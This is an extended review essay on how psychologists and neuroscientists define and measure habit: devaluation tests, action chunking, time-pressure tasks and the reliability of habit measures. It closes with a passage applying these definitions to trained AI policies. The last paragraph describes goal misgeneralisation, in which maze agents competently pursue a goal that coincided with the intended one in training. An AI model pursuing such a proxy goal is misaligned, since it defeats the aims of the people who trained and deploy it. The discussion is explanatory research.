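Neither measure captures the habit itself on the definition that Gardner and colleagues prefer, because slips are behaviour and the questionnaire asks about behaviour. Anna nearly always stops her old response in time, so she could rarely say that she began "before I realize I am doing it". *The Habit Impulse* (Leeho, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to detect the impulse directly. It describes the impulse as an event that a cue triggers in the preparatory stage before behaviour, and that makes a person ready to do something they may or may not go on to do.

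Leeho and colleagues review behavioural tasks, questionnaires, reaction times and brain measures. In some of this work, such as the time-pressure experiments, researchers can separate preparing a response from making it. Most measures of habit, however, capture the result of preparation rather than the preparation itself. Leeho and colleagues conclude that current evidence cannot settle whether the impulse is observable, because failing to find it could mean either that it is absent or that the measure is too crude.

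*Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2026) reports a trial of 313 people who wanted to snack less. Some practised a replacement for the snack, some tried to stop themselves, some put snacks out of reach, and a control group did none of these. In theory, only practising a replacement should change the association between cue and snacking and the impulse it produces. Daily ratings of automaticity fell in all the groups over 13 weeks. They fell faster in the first week for people using any of the three methods than for the control group, but the trial found no difference between the methods.

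The theory may be wrong, or people may not have followed their instructions closely, which Edgren and colleagues list as a limitation. People who have managed not to snack for a few days may also rate their snacking as less automatic, even though the biscuit tin tempts them as much as before. Ratings of behaviour cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A more direct test would be to measure whether people prepare the old response even when they do nothing, for example by recording faint activity in the muscles that would make it. If the cue still produced that activity after the result had lost its value, this would be evidence for an impulse that does not depend on the goal. Researchers would also need to find less activity for responses that people had hardly practised, because an unfamiliar task can also make people's fingers twitch.

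## Habit as a sequence of actions run as one unit

Maria's gym routine may run as a single unit once she has started it. Balleine and Dezfouli define habit by this structure. On their account, a goal-directed controller selects a sequence of actions, called a chunk, because of what the whole sequence achieves, and the actions inside the chunk are the habits.

They expect a habit to have four features: it starts and finishes quickly, takes nearly the same form each time, belongs to a chunked sequence, and persists when its own consequences lose their value or stop depending on it. The last feature is outcome insensitivity, but only to the consequences of single steps. In the dual-system framework, the goal-directed and habit systems compete to control each response, whereas here the goal-directed system starts the habit and takes over again when the chunk ends.

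Engineers call a process open-loop if it runs without checking the results of its steps. In a 1999 experiment, Matsumoto and others trained a monkey to push three buttons as they lit up in a fixed order, then changed which button lit up third. For a trial or two, the monkey still pushed the old third button, even though a different one was lit.

### When a chunk is worth forming

Checking each step takes time, but skipping the check risks a mistake. Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012), turn this trade-off into a formal condition. Suppose an animal in situation *s* takes action *a* and could follow it with *a′* without looking at where *a* has led. On average, this changes the value it can expect by

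*C*(*s*, *a*, *a′*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *V*(*s′*) ]

As before, *T* is the probability of reaching situation *s′*, *Q* is the value of taking *a′* there, and *V* is the value of the best action there. *C* is zero if *a′* is always the best action and negative otherwise. The model joins the two actions into a chunk if

−*C*(*s*, *a*, *a′*) < *R̄* × *τ*

Here *τ* is the time saved by not checking, and *R̄* is the average reward the animal earns per unit of time. The right-hand side is therefore the reward the animal would earn, on average, in the time saved.

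In an example with invented numbers, someone pours a cup of tea and then adds milk. Sniffing the milk first takes 2 seconds, and this person values tea with sour milk 6 units less than black tea.

| Milk is sour | Average reward per second | Expected loss from not sniffing | Value of 2 seconds | Does a chunk form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 cups | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Once in 20 cups | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No |
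| Once in 100 cups | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | No |

In the last row the milk is as reliable as in the first, but the person has little else to gain from the time.

The animal can estimate *C* from its prediction errors, because the error after *a′* reflects how much worse *a′* was than the best action. In the simulations, this estimate starts pessimistic and improves slowly, so chunks form only after long practice.

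Once a chunk has formed, the animal no longer evaluates the steps inside it, so it has no prediction errors to update *C*. Suppose the fridge breaks after the tea drinker has formed the chunk, and one cup in 20 now gets sour milk. The true expected loss rises to 0.30, but the stored value of *C* is still 0.06. The chunk splits back into separate steps only if the average reward falls to 0.03 a second, and a few bad cups may hardly affect that average.

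If a doctor forbids tea altogether, the same person should stop at once. The goal-directed controller represents the outcome of the whole sequence, so it doesn't start the sequence when that outcome has lost its value. Ostlund and others found this pattern in 2009 in rats that pressed two levers in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. After one food lost its value, the rats performed the sequence for that food less often.

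### Where the pellet falls

A rat that presses a lever for pellets seems to be in the same position as the tea drinker whose doctor has forbidden tea, since the pellet comes after the press. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that the rat repeats a cycle of pressing, visiting the food tray and eating. With enough practice, visiting the tray and then pressing the lever become one chunk, so the rat gets the pellet partway through the chunk. In their simulations, devaluing the pellet after 3,000 choices reduced pressing immediately, but devaluing it after 9,000, when the chunk had formed, did not.

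Chunking also solves a problem for cached values, which should change once pressing starts to do harm. Dezfouli and Balleine trained 32 rats to press for sugar solution, half for 120 rewards and half for 360. Later, the solution arrived every 10 seconds, but each press delayed it by another 10. The less trained rats pressed less than controls that received the solution at the same times whether or not they pressed. The overtrained rats did not. This fits the chunking account, in which rats stop updating the value of a press once it is part of a chunk.

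The model also implies that a chunk should break up into separate actions during a long extinction test, because the average reward falls when no food arrives, which makes saving time less valuable. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, tested this on 20 rats that had each earned about 450 rewards. Rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others in the first five minutes (*p* = .91) but less in the last five (*p* = .016). The researchers acknowledge that the absence of food might instead have acted as a change of context, which is probably how Bouton would explain the result.

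They also use chunking to explain why rats with two levers usually stay sensitive to devaluation. If a rat sometimes goes from the tray to the left lever and sometimes to the right, no fixed sequence develops.

The theory's weak point is where a chunk ends. Balleine and Dezfouli cite a 2019 experiment in which rats sometimes pressed and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes only pressed. Devaluation had less effect on the presses that led to the tray, which they count as support. But a chunk of pressing and going to the tray ends with the food, so devaluation should make the rat less willing to start it. The result fits the theory only if the chunk continues past the meal to the next press. Without separate evidence of where a chunk ends, a supporter could explain any case of insensitivity by assuming that the chunk continues past the food.

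### A gambling task with two choices

Chunking may also explain human behaviour that researchers have attributed to cached values. In the two-stage task, a player presses one of two keys to reach one of two slot machines, then presses one of the same keys to play it. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, gave 15 people 270 trials each. Key A led to machine 1 on 70 per cent of trials and to machine 2 on the rest, while key B did the reverse. On each machine, each key won money with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed occasionally.

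Suppose a player presses A, happens to land on machine 2 instead of the usual machine 1, presses B there and wins. A player who plans will start with B next time to get back to machine 2. A player who relies on cached values will start with A, because A came before a win. Real players do some of each, and researchers usually conclude that they mix planning with habit. However, a player who has chunked the two presses will also start with A, because "A then B" has just won. The explanations predict different behavior if A now leads to machine 1.

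| How the player chooses | First press after the win | Second press, if the other machine appears |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | B | Whichever key is better on that machine |
| Cached values | A | Whichever key is better on that machine |
| Chunking | A | B again |

When a different machine appeared, people tended to repeat their second press only if they had won and had repeated their first press (*p* < .008 for the interaction). If winning had simply made them value key B more, they would have repeated it whichever key they had pressed first.

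Reaction times supported the same explanation. After a win, people who had repeated the first press were faster when they also repeated the second than when they changed it. After a loss, repeating the second press was not significantly faster than changing it, so the time needed to switch keys does not explain the difference after a win. The tendency to repeat the whole sequence appeared only when the second press came within about 437 milliseconds. Dezfouli and Balleine also compared eight models with chunks and eight without, and were about 99 per cent confident that the family with chunks had produced the data.

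They concede that this does not rule out cached values altogether. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman adapted the task to measure both processes at once. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) report in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* that both contributed. Researchers who look only at the first press therefore can't tell how much of a person's "model-free" score comes from chunking.

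The task also does not test a central part of the definition, that a goal-directed controller selects the sequence. People might choose "A then B" because they expect it to lead to reward, or because the sequence as a whole has a high cached value. Dezfouli and Balleine say that their results do not distinguish between these explanations. The evidence for goal-directed selection comes mainly from Ostlund's experiments with rats.

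### Five holes in a row

Turner, Svegborn and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, trained rats on a longer sequence. The rats had to poke their noses into five holes from left to right, with no lights to guide them, to earn a sugar pellet. Twelve rats trained once a day for ten days, and another twelve trained twice a day. Before the devaluation tests, the rats ate their fill of sugar pellets on one occasion and grain pellets on another. Both groups poked less after filling up on sugar pellets, so doubling the practice had not made them insensitive to devaluation.

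Until then, a rat that poked the wrong hole could correct itself and carry on. The researchers then divided the 24 rats into two new groups. One continued under this lenient rule. In the other, a rat that made any mistake got a five-second time-out and had to start again from the first hole. By the end, rats under the lenient rule averaged 40 perfect sequences in 139 attempts, and those under the strict rule averaged 79 in 145.

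Rats under the lenient rule remained sensitive to devaluation (*p* < .001), while those under the strict rule showed no significant effect overall (*p* = .07). Turner and colleagues found that the two effects differed (*p* = .002). Fixed order evidently mattered more than the amount of practice, as we would expect on the chunking account. But a *p* of .07 with twelve rats is poor evidence of no effect, and the strict group responded less to the devalued food at the first and third holes. The rats also gave up so quickly without reward that the researchers had to count single pokes instead of complete sequences.

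The chunking explanation also has a theoretical difficulty. The pellet came at the end of the five pokes, so a rat that had chunked them should still have been unwilling to start when it didn't want the pellet. Chunking can explain the strict group's insensitivity only if the chunk included eating the pellet and starting the next attempt. That is possible when a rat can start again immediately, but much less plausible for the rats in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, whose lever retracted for a minute after every five presses. In earlier work with this procedure, the same researchers had found that pressing became automated and relatively insensitive to devaluation. Because these rats couldn't go straight from eating to pressing again, something other than a chunk that included the pellet probably made them insensitive.

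Before training, Turner and colleagues damaged the dorsomedial striatum in one group of rats and the dorsolateral striatum in another. By the end of training, the dorsomedial group completed an average of 117 correct sequences and the dorsolateral group 67. The dorsolateral group spent longer than the dorsomedial group at the first two holes but was as quick at the later ones, which suggests that the dorsolateral striatum helps to start a sequence more than to run it. The researchers did not give these rats the devaluation test, so the results are evidence about fluent sequences, not outcome insensitivity.

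In a 2013 experiment, Kyle Smith and Ann Graybiel recorded brain activity in rats as they learned to run a maze. Cells in the dorsolateral striatum came to fire mainly at the beginning and end of each run, which many researchers regard as a sign of chunking. This pattern formed early and tracked how automatic the running was, but it did not change when the reward lost its value. A similar pattern in the infralimbic cortex formed only late in overtraining, and it closely tracked whether the running was habitual by the devaluation test. If the striatal pattern marks a chunk, the rats had chunked their runs well before they became insensitive to the reward.

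### A month of practice on a phone

Human studies have used longer sequences and more practice, but devaluation has been hard to test in them. In *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Banca and colleagues asked people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and healthy volunteers to practise sequences of finger movements on a phone every day for a month. Both groups learned the sequences, and the researchers concluded that the sequences became equally automatic in the two groups.

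The design did not allow a standard devaluation test. In a follow-up, participants instead chose between a practised sequence and an easier new one. When money was at stake, both groups generally chose in a goal-directed way. When the new sequence only saved effort, the patients tended to prefer the longer, familiar one. A reviewer argued that the choices about money counted against calling the sequences habits. Banca and colleagues replied that the sequences met Balleine and Dezfouli's other three marks of habit, but agreed to call them "procedural habits".

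On the chunking definition, the reviewer's objection fails because the goal-directed controller is supposed to choose between whole sequences according to the rewards they bring. To test the fourth mark, the researchers would have had to change the result of a step *within* a sequence. But the definition has trouble separating habit from skill, since a tennis serve is also a fast, uniform sequence that the player chooses as a whole. Watson and colleagues warn that if researchers call every fluent sequence a habit, it becomes unclear what they are studying.

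*Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a single step. A red dot jumped between four positions, and 31 people pressed the matching key each time. The researchers did not tell them that the dot followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions. Participants went through the sequence more than 600 times over two days. In the test blocks, every second repetition left out one position, and pressing the key for that position counted as a slip.

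From the first test to the last, slips increased in 29 of the 31 people by more than measurement error could explain. Their median response time fell from 343 to 251 milliseconds. Someone who waits to see the dot has no reason to press the missing key, so the slips suggest that people were responding before they saw it. However, people with shorter response times made many more slips (correlations of −0.58 to −0.84), and the time limit became shorter as people improved. Practice may therefore have increased slips partly by making people respond sooner, which was also a difficulty with the old keys in the time-pressure experiment.

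Slips also do not show that people ran the 12 presses as one unit, because a chain of separate S-R associations, in which each press is the cue for the next, would produce the same errors. Balleine and Dezfouli themselves suggest that chunks form through links of this kind, with the feel of one movement prompting the next. They also propose a representation of the whole chunk that the goal-directed controller can select, but a slip in the middle of a sequence is not evidence for such a representation.

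### Habits with only one step

The chunking account can explain the broken light switch, even though flicking it looks like a habit with a single step. Someone who comes home every evening opens the door, flicks the switch and puts down their bag. The light is a result partway through this sequence, so they flick the switch even when they know it is broken.

The time-pressure experiment with Phoenician letters is harder to explain as a sequence run as one unit. Each letter required one key press, and the letters came in no fixed order, so one press could not lead to the next. Dezfouli and Balleine's own model implies that no chunk forms when the next cue is unpredictable. Yet after four days of practice, people who had to hurry went back to the old keys. If these responses were habits, a habit does not have to be part of a longer sequence.

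If supporters counted a key press as a sequence of smaller movements, such as lowering and lifting the finger, someone's first press would also be a sequence, and the definition would no longer distinguish a habit from any other movement. Practice also speeds up responses that do not form a sequence. When Grundmann and colleagues moved the dot at random, people responded about 29 milliseconds faster on the second day than on the first, compared with 93 milliseconds faster for the repeating sequence. Some of the 29 milliseconds may reflect familiarity with the task.

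*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* argues that chunking is difficult to apply to free lever pressing, where an animal can respond whenever it likes, because nothing marks where a trial starts or ends. The paper instead treats behaviour as a network of responses that the animal moves between.

The definition also has an odd consequence for sequences that stay sensitive to their final result. If someone makes tea every morning but would stop as soon as they stopped liking tea, pouring the water is a habit but making tea is not. To count the whole activity as a habit, a supporter of the definition has to treat it as part of a larger chunk, such as getting ready for work. That claim needs evidence for the same reason that an appeal to a hidden goal does.

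Timing could show where a chunk begins and ends. After training, Turner's rats spent longest at the first hole, sped up until the fourth and slowed down slightly at the fifth, as expected of a chunk with a boundary at each end. Researchers could use pauses like these to locate a chunk before devaluing an outcome either inside it or at its end. If chunking is what makes behaviour insensitive, the animal should ignore a devaluation inside the chunk but respond to one at its end. Results from the five-press rats suggest that some animals will ignore both. On present evidence, chunking is better seen as one effect of practice, and a possible cause of outcome insensitivity, than as what makes something a habit.

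Such an experiment could also settle a point on which two versions of the theory differ. In the 2012 model, an animal can start a chunk only from the situation where it learned to start it, so a rat placed halfway through the sequence should choose its next action based on that action's expected result. In the 2019 version, a single familiar step can set off the rest of the chain. For example, someone who only means to take off their shoes may take off their socks as well.

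## Do the proposed marks of habit occur together?

The behaviours that survive devaluation may not always be the fast, cue-triggered and chunked ones, so the choice of definition can change which behaviours count as habits. In a 2013 experiment with rats running a maze, the brain activity that many researchers take as a sign of chunking appeared well before the rats became insensitive to the reward. Several recent studies have compared measures of habit in people.

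### One course of training, two tests

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei and colleagues (2026) trained two groups identically but tested them differently. Participants played Sam, a character who liked meeting people and being outdoors and could do both by volunteering. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations, and participants learned whether Sam should phone each one or cycle to it. A correct response earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape, depending on the building. Everyone completed 1,440 trials over six days.

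The experimenters then told 29 people that Sam was now bored with, for example, landscapes, and that they should stop responding to the buildings that led to landscapes. They told the other 28 that two of the organisations now preferred the other method of contact. Both groups had to respond exactly on a tone, and the building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before the tone. If the practised response is ready sooner than the considered one, both groups should make more unwanted responses when they have less time to prepare.

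| Time to prepare | Old responses after the method changed | Practised responses after devaluation | Habit index, changed method | Habit index, devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | baseline | baseline | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 s | −19.4 points | +3.8 points | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 s | −26.7 points | +6.6 points | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 s | −27.8 points | +5.6 points | 0.10 | 0.32 |

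The second and third columns give changes in percentage points from the shortest preparation times. The habit index is 1 minus the difference between how often people made the practised response when it was still right and how often they made it when it was wrong. An index of 0 means complete adjustment and 1 means none.

With more time, people made far fewer old responses after the method of contact changed, but slightly more practised responses after devaluation. Much of that increase came from two people who did the opposite of what they were asked. Without them, only the rise at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds was still significant.

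The habit index fell with more preparation time in both tests, but much less after devaluation. Even that small fall is doubtful evidence about habit. Between the shortest and longest preparation times, people became about 6 percentage points more likely to respond to buildings that still led to something valuable, and about half a point more likely to respond to those they should have ignored. (These figures count presses of either button, while the table counts only the practised one.) The index fell because people with more time missed fewer of the responses they should have made, even though they made no fewer mistaken responses.

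Rafei and colleagues think the devaluation test may hide slips, because people have to decide whether to respond at all and someone in a hurry may hold back. When the method of contact changes, people have to press something, so the old response can appear. Hennessy and others had found a similar difference in younger adults. Under time pressure, participants showed tentative signs of habit when an outcome gained value and they had to start responding, but not when it lost value and they had to stop.

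Some people may also have forgotten the outcomes or never accepted that Sam's tastes had changed. Over the six days, correct answers about which building led to which picture fell from 93 to 79 per cent. Among everyone except the two people who did the opposite, those who remembered less tended to have a higher habit index (a correlation of −0.39). The experimenters corrected people's mistakes before the test but did not check whether anyone now valued the outcome less. They attribute the different results to the tasks and the scoring, and do not claim to have found two kinds of habit.

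The experiment also lacked a group with little training. At the shortest preparation times, participants were right 89 per cent of the time when the method of contact had stayed the same and 64 per cent when it had changed. Guessing would lower both figures by about the same amount, so it does not explain the gap. But participants had seen each building 360 times in training and had practised the new methods only briefly, so they may just have been slow to recall the new instructions. Hardwick and colleagues' comparison with minimal practice makes slow recall a less likely explanation for their task.

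### The same people on different tasks

Nobody in that experiment took both tests, so it cannot show whether people who look habitual on one also look habitual on the other. In *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure*, Martínez-López and colleagues trained the same people for four days on each of two tasks. One task measured habit by how often people made an old response under time pressure after the correct response had changed. The other measured it by how much people slowed down when a change in an outcome's value required a response other than the practised one.

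According to Martínez-López and colleagues, only these two laboratory tasks had shown more habit in people after extensive training than after minimal training. Both measures were reliable, but they were not associated with each other.

Nebe and colleagues compared six tasks. Two used outcome devaluation, one with snacks that people ate until they were full and one with rewards worth money. A third used contingency degradation, and a fourth was a version of the two-stage task, which they scored for reliance on cached values. The last two were new and measured the effect of repetition.

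In one of the new tasks, participants chose between shapes worth 1 to 9 points. Some pairs of shapes were worth the same, but one shape appeared mostly beside worse shapes and the other mostly beside better ones, so participants chose the first far more often. When the two appeared together, participants tended to prefer the one they had chosen more. Repetition had about a tenth as much influence on choices as points did. In the other new task, a frame showed participants which figure to pick, and they received no reward. When they could later choose freely, they slightly favoured the figures they had picked more often (*p* = .039).

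Before collecting the data, Nebe and colleagues decided that correlations above 0.50 would indicate that the tasks measured the same thing. Among the 208 people in this analysis, the correlation furthest from zero was −0.09 for scores based on choices, and the highest was 0.20 for response times. No score correlated as strongly as 0.3 with questionnaires about everyday habits. The participants do not seem to have been unusual, because the four older tasks produced the same effects as in the original studies.

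Two details weaken Nebe and colleagues' study as a test of whether the marks of habit occur together. People adjusted well when the experimenters degraded the contingency, so that task may have produced few habits to detect. To save time, each person did either that task or the devaluation task with money, but not both. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically, so the correlation between the two tasks depends on those estimates.

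The questionnaires may also have measured something else. Their scores correlated up to 0.59 with anxiety and 0.60 with chronic stress, while the task scores correlated only weakly with either. Perhaps anxious people like routine, or notice it more. There is still some evidence that the marks occur together. Nebe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who reported more automaticity were less sensitive to contingency degradation.

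### What noisy scores could hide

Two measures of the same thing can appear unrelated if both are noisy. A score is reliable to the extent that measuring the same person again gives a similar result. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Habit scores are prone to noise because many of them subtract one measurement from another, which keeps the noise in both and removes much of what they share. *A systematic review and an internal consistency analysis of behavioral habit measures* (2025) reports a reanalysis of public data from eight studies using seven kinds of task. Reliability, measured by repeatedly splitting each person's data into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed, ranged from 0.17 to 0.77. The next table shows what correlation would be observed at those reliabilities if the true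 correlation were perfect or 0.5.

| Reliability of the two scores | Observed, if the true correlation is 1 | Observed, if the true correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.17 and 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.77 and 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

A study of 208 people would detect a correlation of 0.09 only about a quarter of the time. Nebe and colleagues did not measure the reliability of their tasks and acknowledge that it may have been low, so their results could hide a moderate relationship. Low reliability is much less likely to explain what Martínez-López and colleagues found, because both of their measures were reliable.

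Both studies also call for caution because each task trained a different behaviour. The correlations therefore show whether people who form a strong habit in one task also form one in another. Someone can bite their nails out of habit and have no habit of jogging. If habits form separately for each behaviour, scores on different tasks would not correlate even if every habit were fast, triggered by a cue and insensitive to its outcome.

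Few researchers have measured several of the marks on one behaviour, which is necessary to find out whether they occur together. The Johns Hopkins mice became insensitive to devaluation and automatic in their movements after the same sudden switch. But in the skateboarding game, practice made responses feel more automatic without detectably increasing slips. The correlations are therefore a good reason not to use these tasks interchangeably to measure how prone someone is to habit, though they are only weak evidence that a typical habit lacks some of the marks.

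### Leaving the cause out

The disagreement between measures matters more or less depending on what a definition of habit is for. De Houwer wants a definition to identify what researchers need to explain, so he would leave out S-R associations, which are one possible explanation.

He sees two drawbacks to including them. First, researchers often cannot tell whether a behaviour is a habit, because nobody can observe a cause directly and an association in memory is especially hard to verify. Second, researchers may overlook other causes. These include stored episodes and the processes described by predictive coding, a family of theories in which the brain builds a model of the world and uses it to act with little effort. On these theories, a habit might be behaviour guided by a simple model that leaves out the person's larger goals. If habits are S-R associations by definition, such behaviour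 cannot be a habit, even if it looks like one.

Sciences often define things by their causes. Doctors define influenza by a virus rather than by fever and aches, which many infections produce, and this helps them choose the right treatment. But doctors can test for the virus separately from the fever, whereas researchers mostly infer an S-R association from the persistence it is supposed to explain. De Houwer's objection would be much weaker if experiments like Colwill's, in which a light seemed to prompt a particular response, became a routine test for such associations.

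De Houwer's advice keeps the hardest part of the definition, that a habit does not depend on goals. This is also a claim about causes, and he admits that it is difficult to verify. If researchers dropped it too and defined habit by automaticity alone, they would blur a distinction he calls fundamental, between behaviour that depends on goals and behaviour that does not. The distinction matters because changing people's goals affects only behaviour that depends on those goals. He does not recommend one definition for everybody.

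Watson and colleagues reply that something other than the current goal must produce slips such as driving to work by accident, and they consider S-R associations the simplest explanation. They may be right, but this supports using S-R associations to explain habit, which De Houwer allows, rather than to define it.

### Habit as a representation

In *A definition of habit for socio-economics*, Fleetwood (2019) takes nearly the opposite view. He sorts eight definitions from economics and psychology, rejects seven, and concludes that a habit is "a cognitive representation of a cue-action response". He calls this a taxonomic definition, one that gives the fewest properties needed to separate habits from things such as norms and stereotypes. He also wants it to capture what a habit really is, as "water is H₂O" does for water, and not just how people use the word.

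Some of Fleetwood's reasons are persuasive. A habit cannot be an action if it also causes that action. It also cannot be a regular pattern of actions, because a film-goer who always buys popcorn still has the habit on an evening when they can't afford any. Economists sometimes treat habit as a stock of past consumption, which leaves out the cue. Fleetwood agrees that people acquire and activate habits automatically, but denies that a habit is therefore a form of automaticity.

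On this definition, speed, ratings of automaticity and outcome insensitivity are all signs used to diagnose habit, so they can give conflicting results without threatening the definition. But an experimenter who gets such results still doesn't know which to trust. Fleetwood also wants a definition to be short and to leave out how habits form, but his short definition covers someone who has just read the instruction "press left at red", because that person already has a representation that links a cue to an action. To exclude this case, he needs a fuller description that he gives elsewhere, in which the person has regularly met the cue and made the response, and stores the link in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things. That description includes how the habit formed, which he wanted to leave out.

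### Adding more marks

Watson and colleagues would keep outcome devaluation and add positive signs of habit, such as speed, uniform movements and a stable context. They would add these partly because researchers often cannot devalue the result of an everyday behaviour such as brushing one's teeth. They describe a 2020 experiment by Ceceli and others that used a habit people already had, so it required no training or devaluation. Participants found it harder to hold back when the stop signal was green than when it was red, purple or blue, presumably because green usually means "go".

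The signs can conflict. A practised sequence may be fast and uniform and still stop as soon as its result loses value. If the devaluation test decides such cases, the other signs are only diagnostic, and the definition still depends on a null result. Otherwise, researchers need a rule for combining the signs.

One possible rule requires several features but no particular one. In *A Critical Review of Habit Learning and the Basal Ganglia*, Seger and Spiering (2011) identify five features that are common in definitions of habit learning but not universal: habits are automatic, inflexible, unconscious, slow to learn and insensitive to changes in the reward's value. According to Fleetwood, Foerde also proposed a set of defining attributes in 2018. *Bad habits–good goals?* describes a habit as a specific response that a person has often made in a specific context, that comes to mind rapidly and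 that resists change to some extent.

If a behaviour needed only three of Seger and Spiering's five features to count as a habit, two habits could share just one feature. One could be automatic, unconscious and slow to learn, and the other slow to learn, inflexible and insensitive to reward. This would be acceptable if the features usually occurred together, because a behaviour with three of them would probably have the others, and we could infer those without checking. Otherwise, knowing that a behaviour is a habit would let us infer only that it has at least three of the five features.

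### Several kinds of habit

Researchers could instead accept that there are several kinds of habit and give each its own name. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* sets a small precedent with its term "procedural habits". Du and Haith, whose work Rafei and colleagues describe, distinguish habits of preparing a response from habits of initiating one. After a day of training, they found much stronger evidence of habit when people had to switch to another response than when people had to withhold one. They found an effect of overtraining on withholding only for associations that people had already learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

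Separate names for automaticity and outcome insensitivity would prevent some confusion. Edgren and colleagues describe habits as cue-behaviour associations characterised by automaticity, and soon afterwards call outcome insensitivity "a defining feature" of habitual behaviour. Someone who reaches for biscuits automatically but stops once the biscuits go stale seems to have a habit by the first description but not by the second.

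Wood and colleagues offer the best argument against dividing habit into several kinds. They think a single kind of habit memory, which activates a response rapidly and changes slowly, can explain why people sometimes act on habit and sometimes pursue their goals. If so, switching and withholding may be two ways of detecting the same habit, one less sensitive than the other. A low correlation is not enough to justify a new kind of habit. If it were, we might have to accept a separate kind for each of the six tasks that Nebe and colleagues compared.

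Separate names would be better justified if different kinds of habit responded to different treatments. Rafei and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to stop smoking may do better by replacing cigarettes with chewing gum than by just abstaining, because withholding a response demands more self-control. However, Edgren and colleagues found no difference in how quickly ratings of automaticity fell between replacing a snack and trying to stop oneself from eating it.

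Any change of definition could also weaken comparisons with about fifty years of animal research. Most of those animals counted as habitual because they did not respond to devaluation. If psychologists redefine human habit as behaviour that feels automatic, they can no longer assume that findings about the dorsolateral striatum apply to it. Using separate names for outcome insensitivity and the feeling of automaticity would weaken the comparisons less, since "outcome-insensitive responding" could mean the same in rats and people. Health psychologists would then need separate evidence before they used the rat findings to explain flossing or snacking.

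The animal work is less uniform than this argument implies. Smith and Graybiel describe several ways of measuring habits in animals and note that these can overlap. Watson and colleagues report that making food nauseating reveals insensitivity more reliably than letting animals eat their fill, and that animals working for sugar solution become insensitive sooner than those working for pellets. Two laboratories that use devaluation may therefore disagree about when a habit has formed.

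Behaviorist Book Club's *Making and breaking habits* summarises Handel and Smith's 2024 review of how animal laboratories define and test habits. By this account, habits do not replace goal-directed learning, and Bouton's work suggests the same. If so, the mixed human results are less surprising, because a person could respond to a change in value in one test but not in another without losing or gaining a habit in between.

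## What each definition says about a trained AI policy

Researchers can copy a trained AI system exactly, return it to the same situation repeatedly and switch off chosen parts of it. They can't do any of this with a person, so it should be easier to decide whether an AI system's behaviour is habitual than whether a person's is. The thing to classify is the system's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Most of the policies discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and developers usually fix them before deploying the system.

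Classifying a behavior as a habit is useful if it helps predict what a system will do in situations that were not in its training. A looser use of "habit" would not help much. *AgentHabit* (2026), for instance, profiles AI systems by tendencies that recur across tasks, such as how thoroughly they check their work. Careful checking could come from a fixed response to a cue or from a plan, and a stricter definition has to separate the two.

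### One maze, four systems

Suppose a maze has a single junction. The left arm leads to a coin that earns 10 points during training, and the right arm leads to a gem that earns 6. Four systems turn left for the coin:

1. A trial-and-error learner has cached values of 10 for turning left and 6 for turning right, and takes the higher.
2. A planner has learned a model in which left leads to the coin and right to the gem, and it keeps a separate estimate of what each object is worth.
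3. A goal network receives the name of a target along with a picture of the maze. It has practised with both targets, and its present target is the coin.
4. A language-model agent reads a description of the maze, including what each object earns, and writes its next move. It runs on a language model, a network trained to predict text.

The designers now make the coin worthless. They can change the scoring rule without telling the systems, let a system find a coin elsewhere and earn nothing for it (much as a rat eats pellets away from the lever and falls ill), or change the target or the instructions. They then put each system back at the start and offer no points during the test. The table shows where each system turns if its weights stay fixed, though the planner can still revise its estimates and the language-model agent can still read a record of recent events.

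| System | Scoring rule changes, unannounced | Worthless coin met elsewhere | Target or instructions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error learner | Left | Left | Has no such input |
| Planner | Left | Right | Has no such input |
| Goal network | Left | Left | Right |
| Language-model agent | Left | Right, if it uses the record | Right, if it acts on the message |

### Which outcome lost its value?

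In the first column every system turns left, even the planner. The training procedure uses the points to adjust the weights, and most policies no longer receive them once the weights are fixed. Without them, a policy with fixed weights cannot respond to an unannounced change in the training reward, however it works inside. The change is like poisoning a rat's pellets in the storeroom and never letting it taste one. If "the outcome" means the training reward, all such policies are outcome-insensitive, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

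The reacquisition test, the usual check that devaluation has worked, fails here too. Because the trial-and-error learner's cached values are fixed, it would still turn left on its thousandth visit even if it lost 100 points at every coin. Its behaviour cannot show whether the devaluation took effect, so the experimenter has to inspect the stored values.

The second column concerns a result that the policy itself represents, which is closer to what Tolman meant. Here the planner turns right and the trial-and-error learner turns left, as defenders of the definition would want. But an observer often doesn't know which result a policy represents. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts maze experiments in which the cheese was always in the upper-right corner during training. In later tests, the agents navigated competently to the wrong place and ignored the cheese. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation,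 in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

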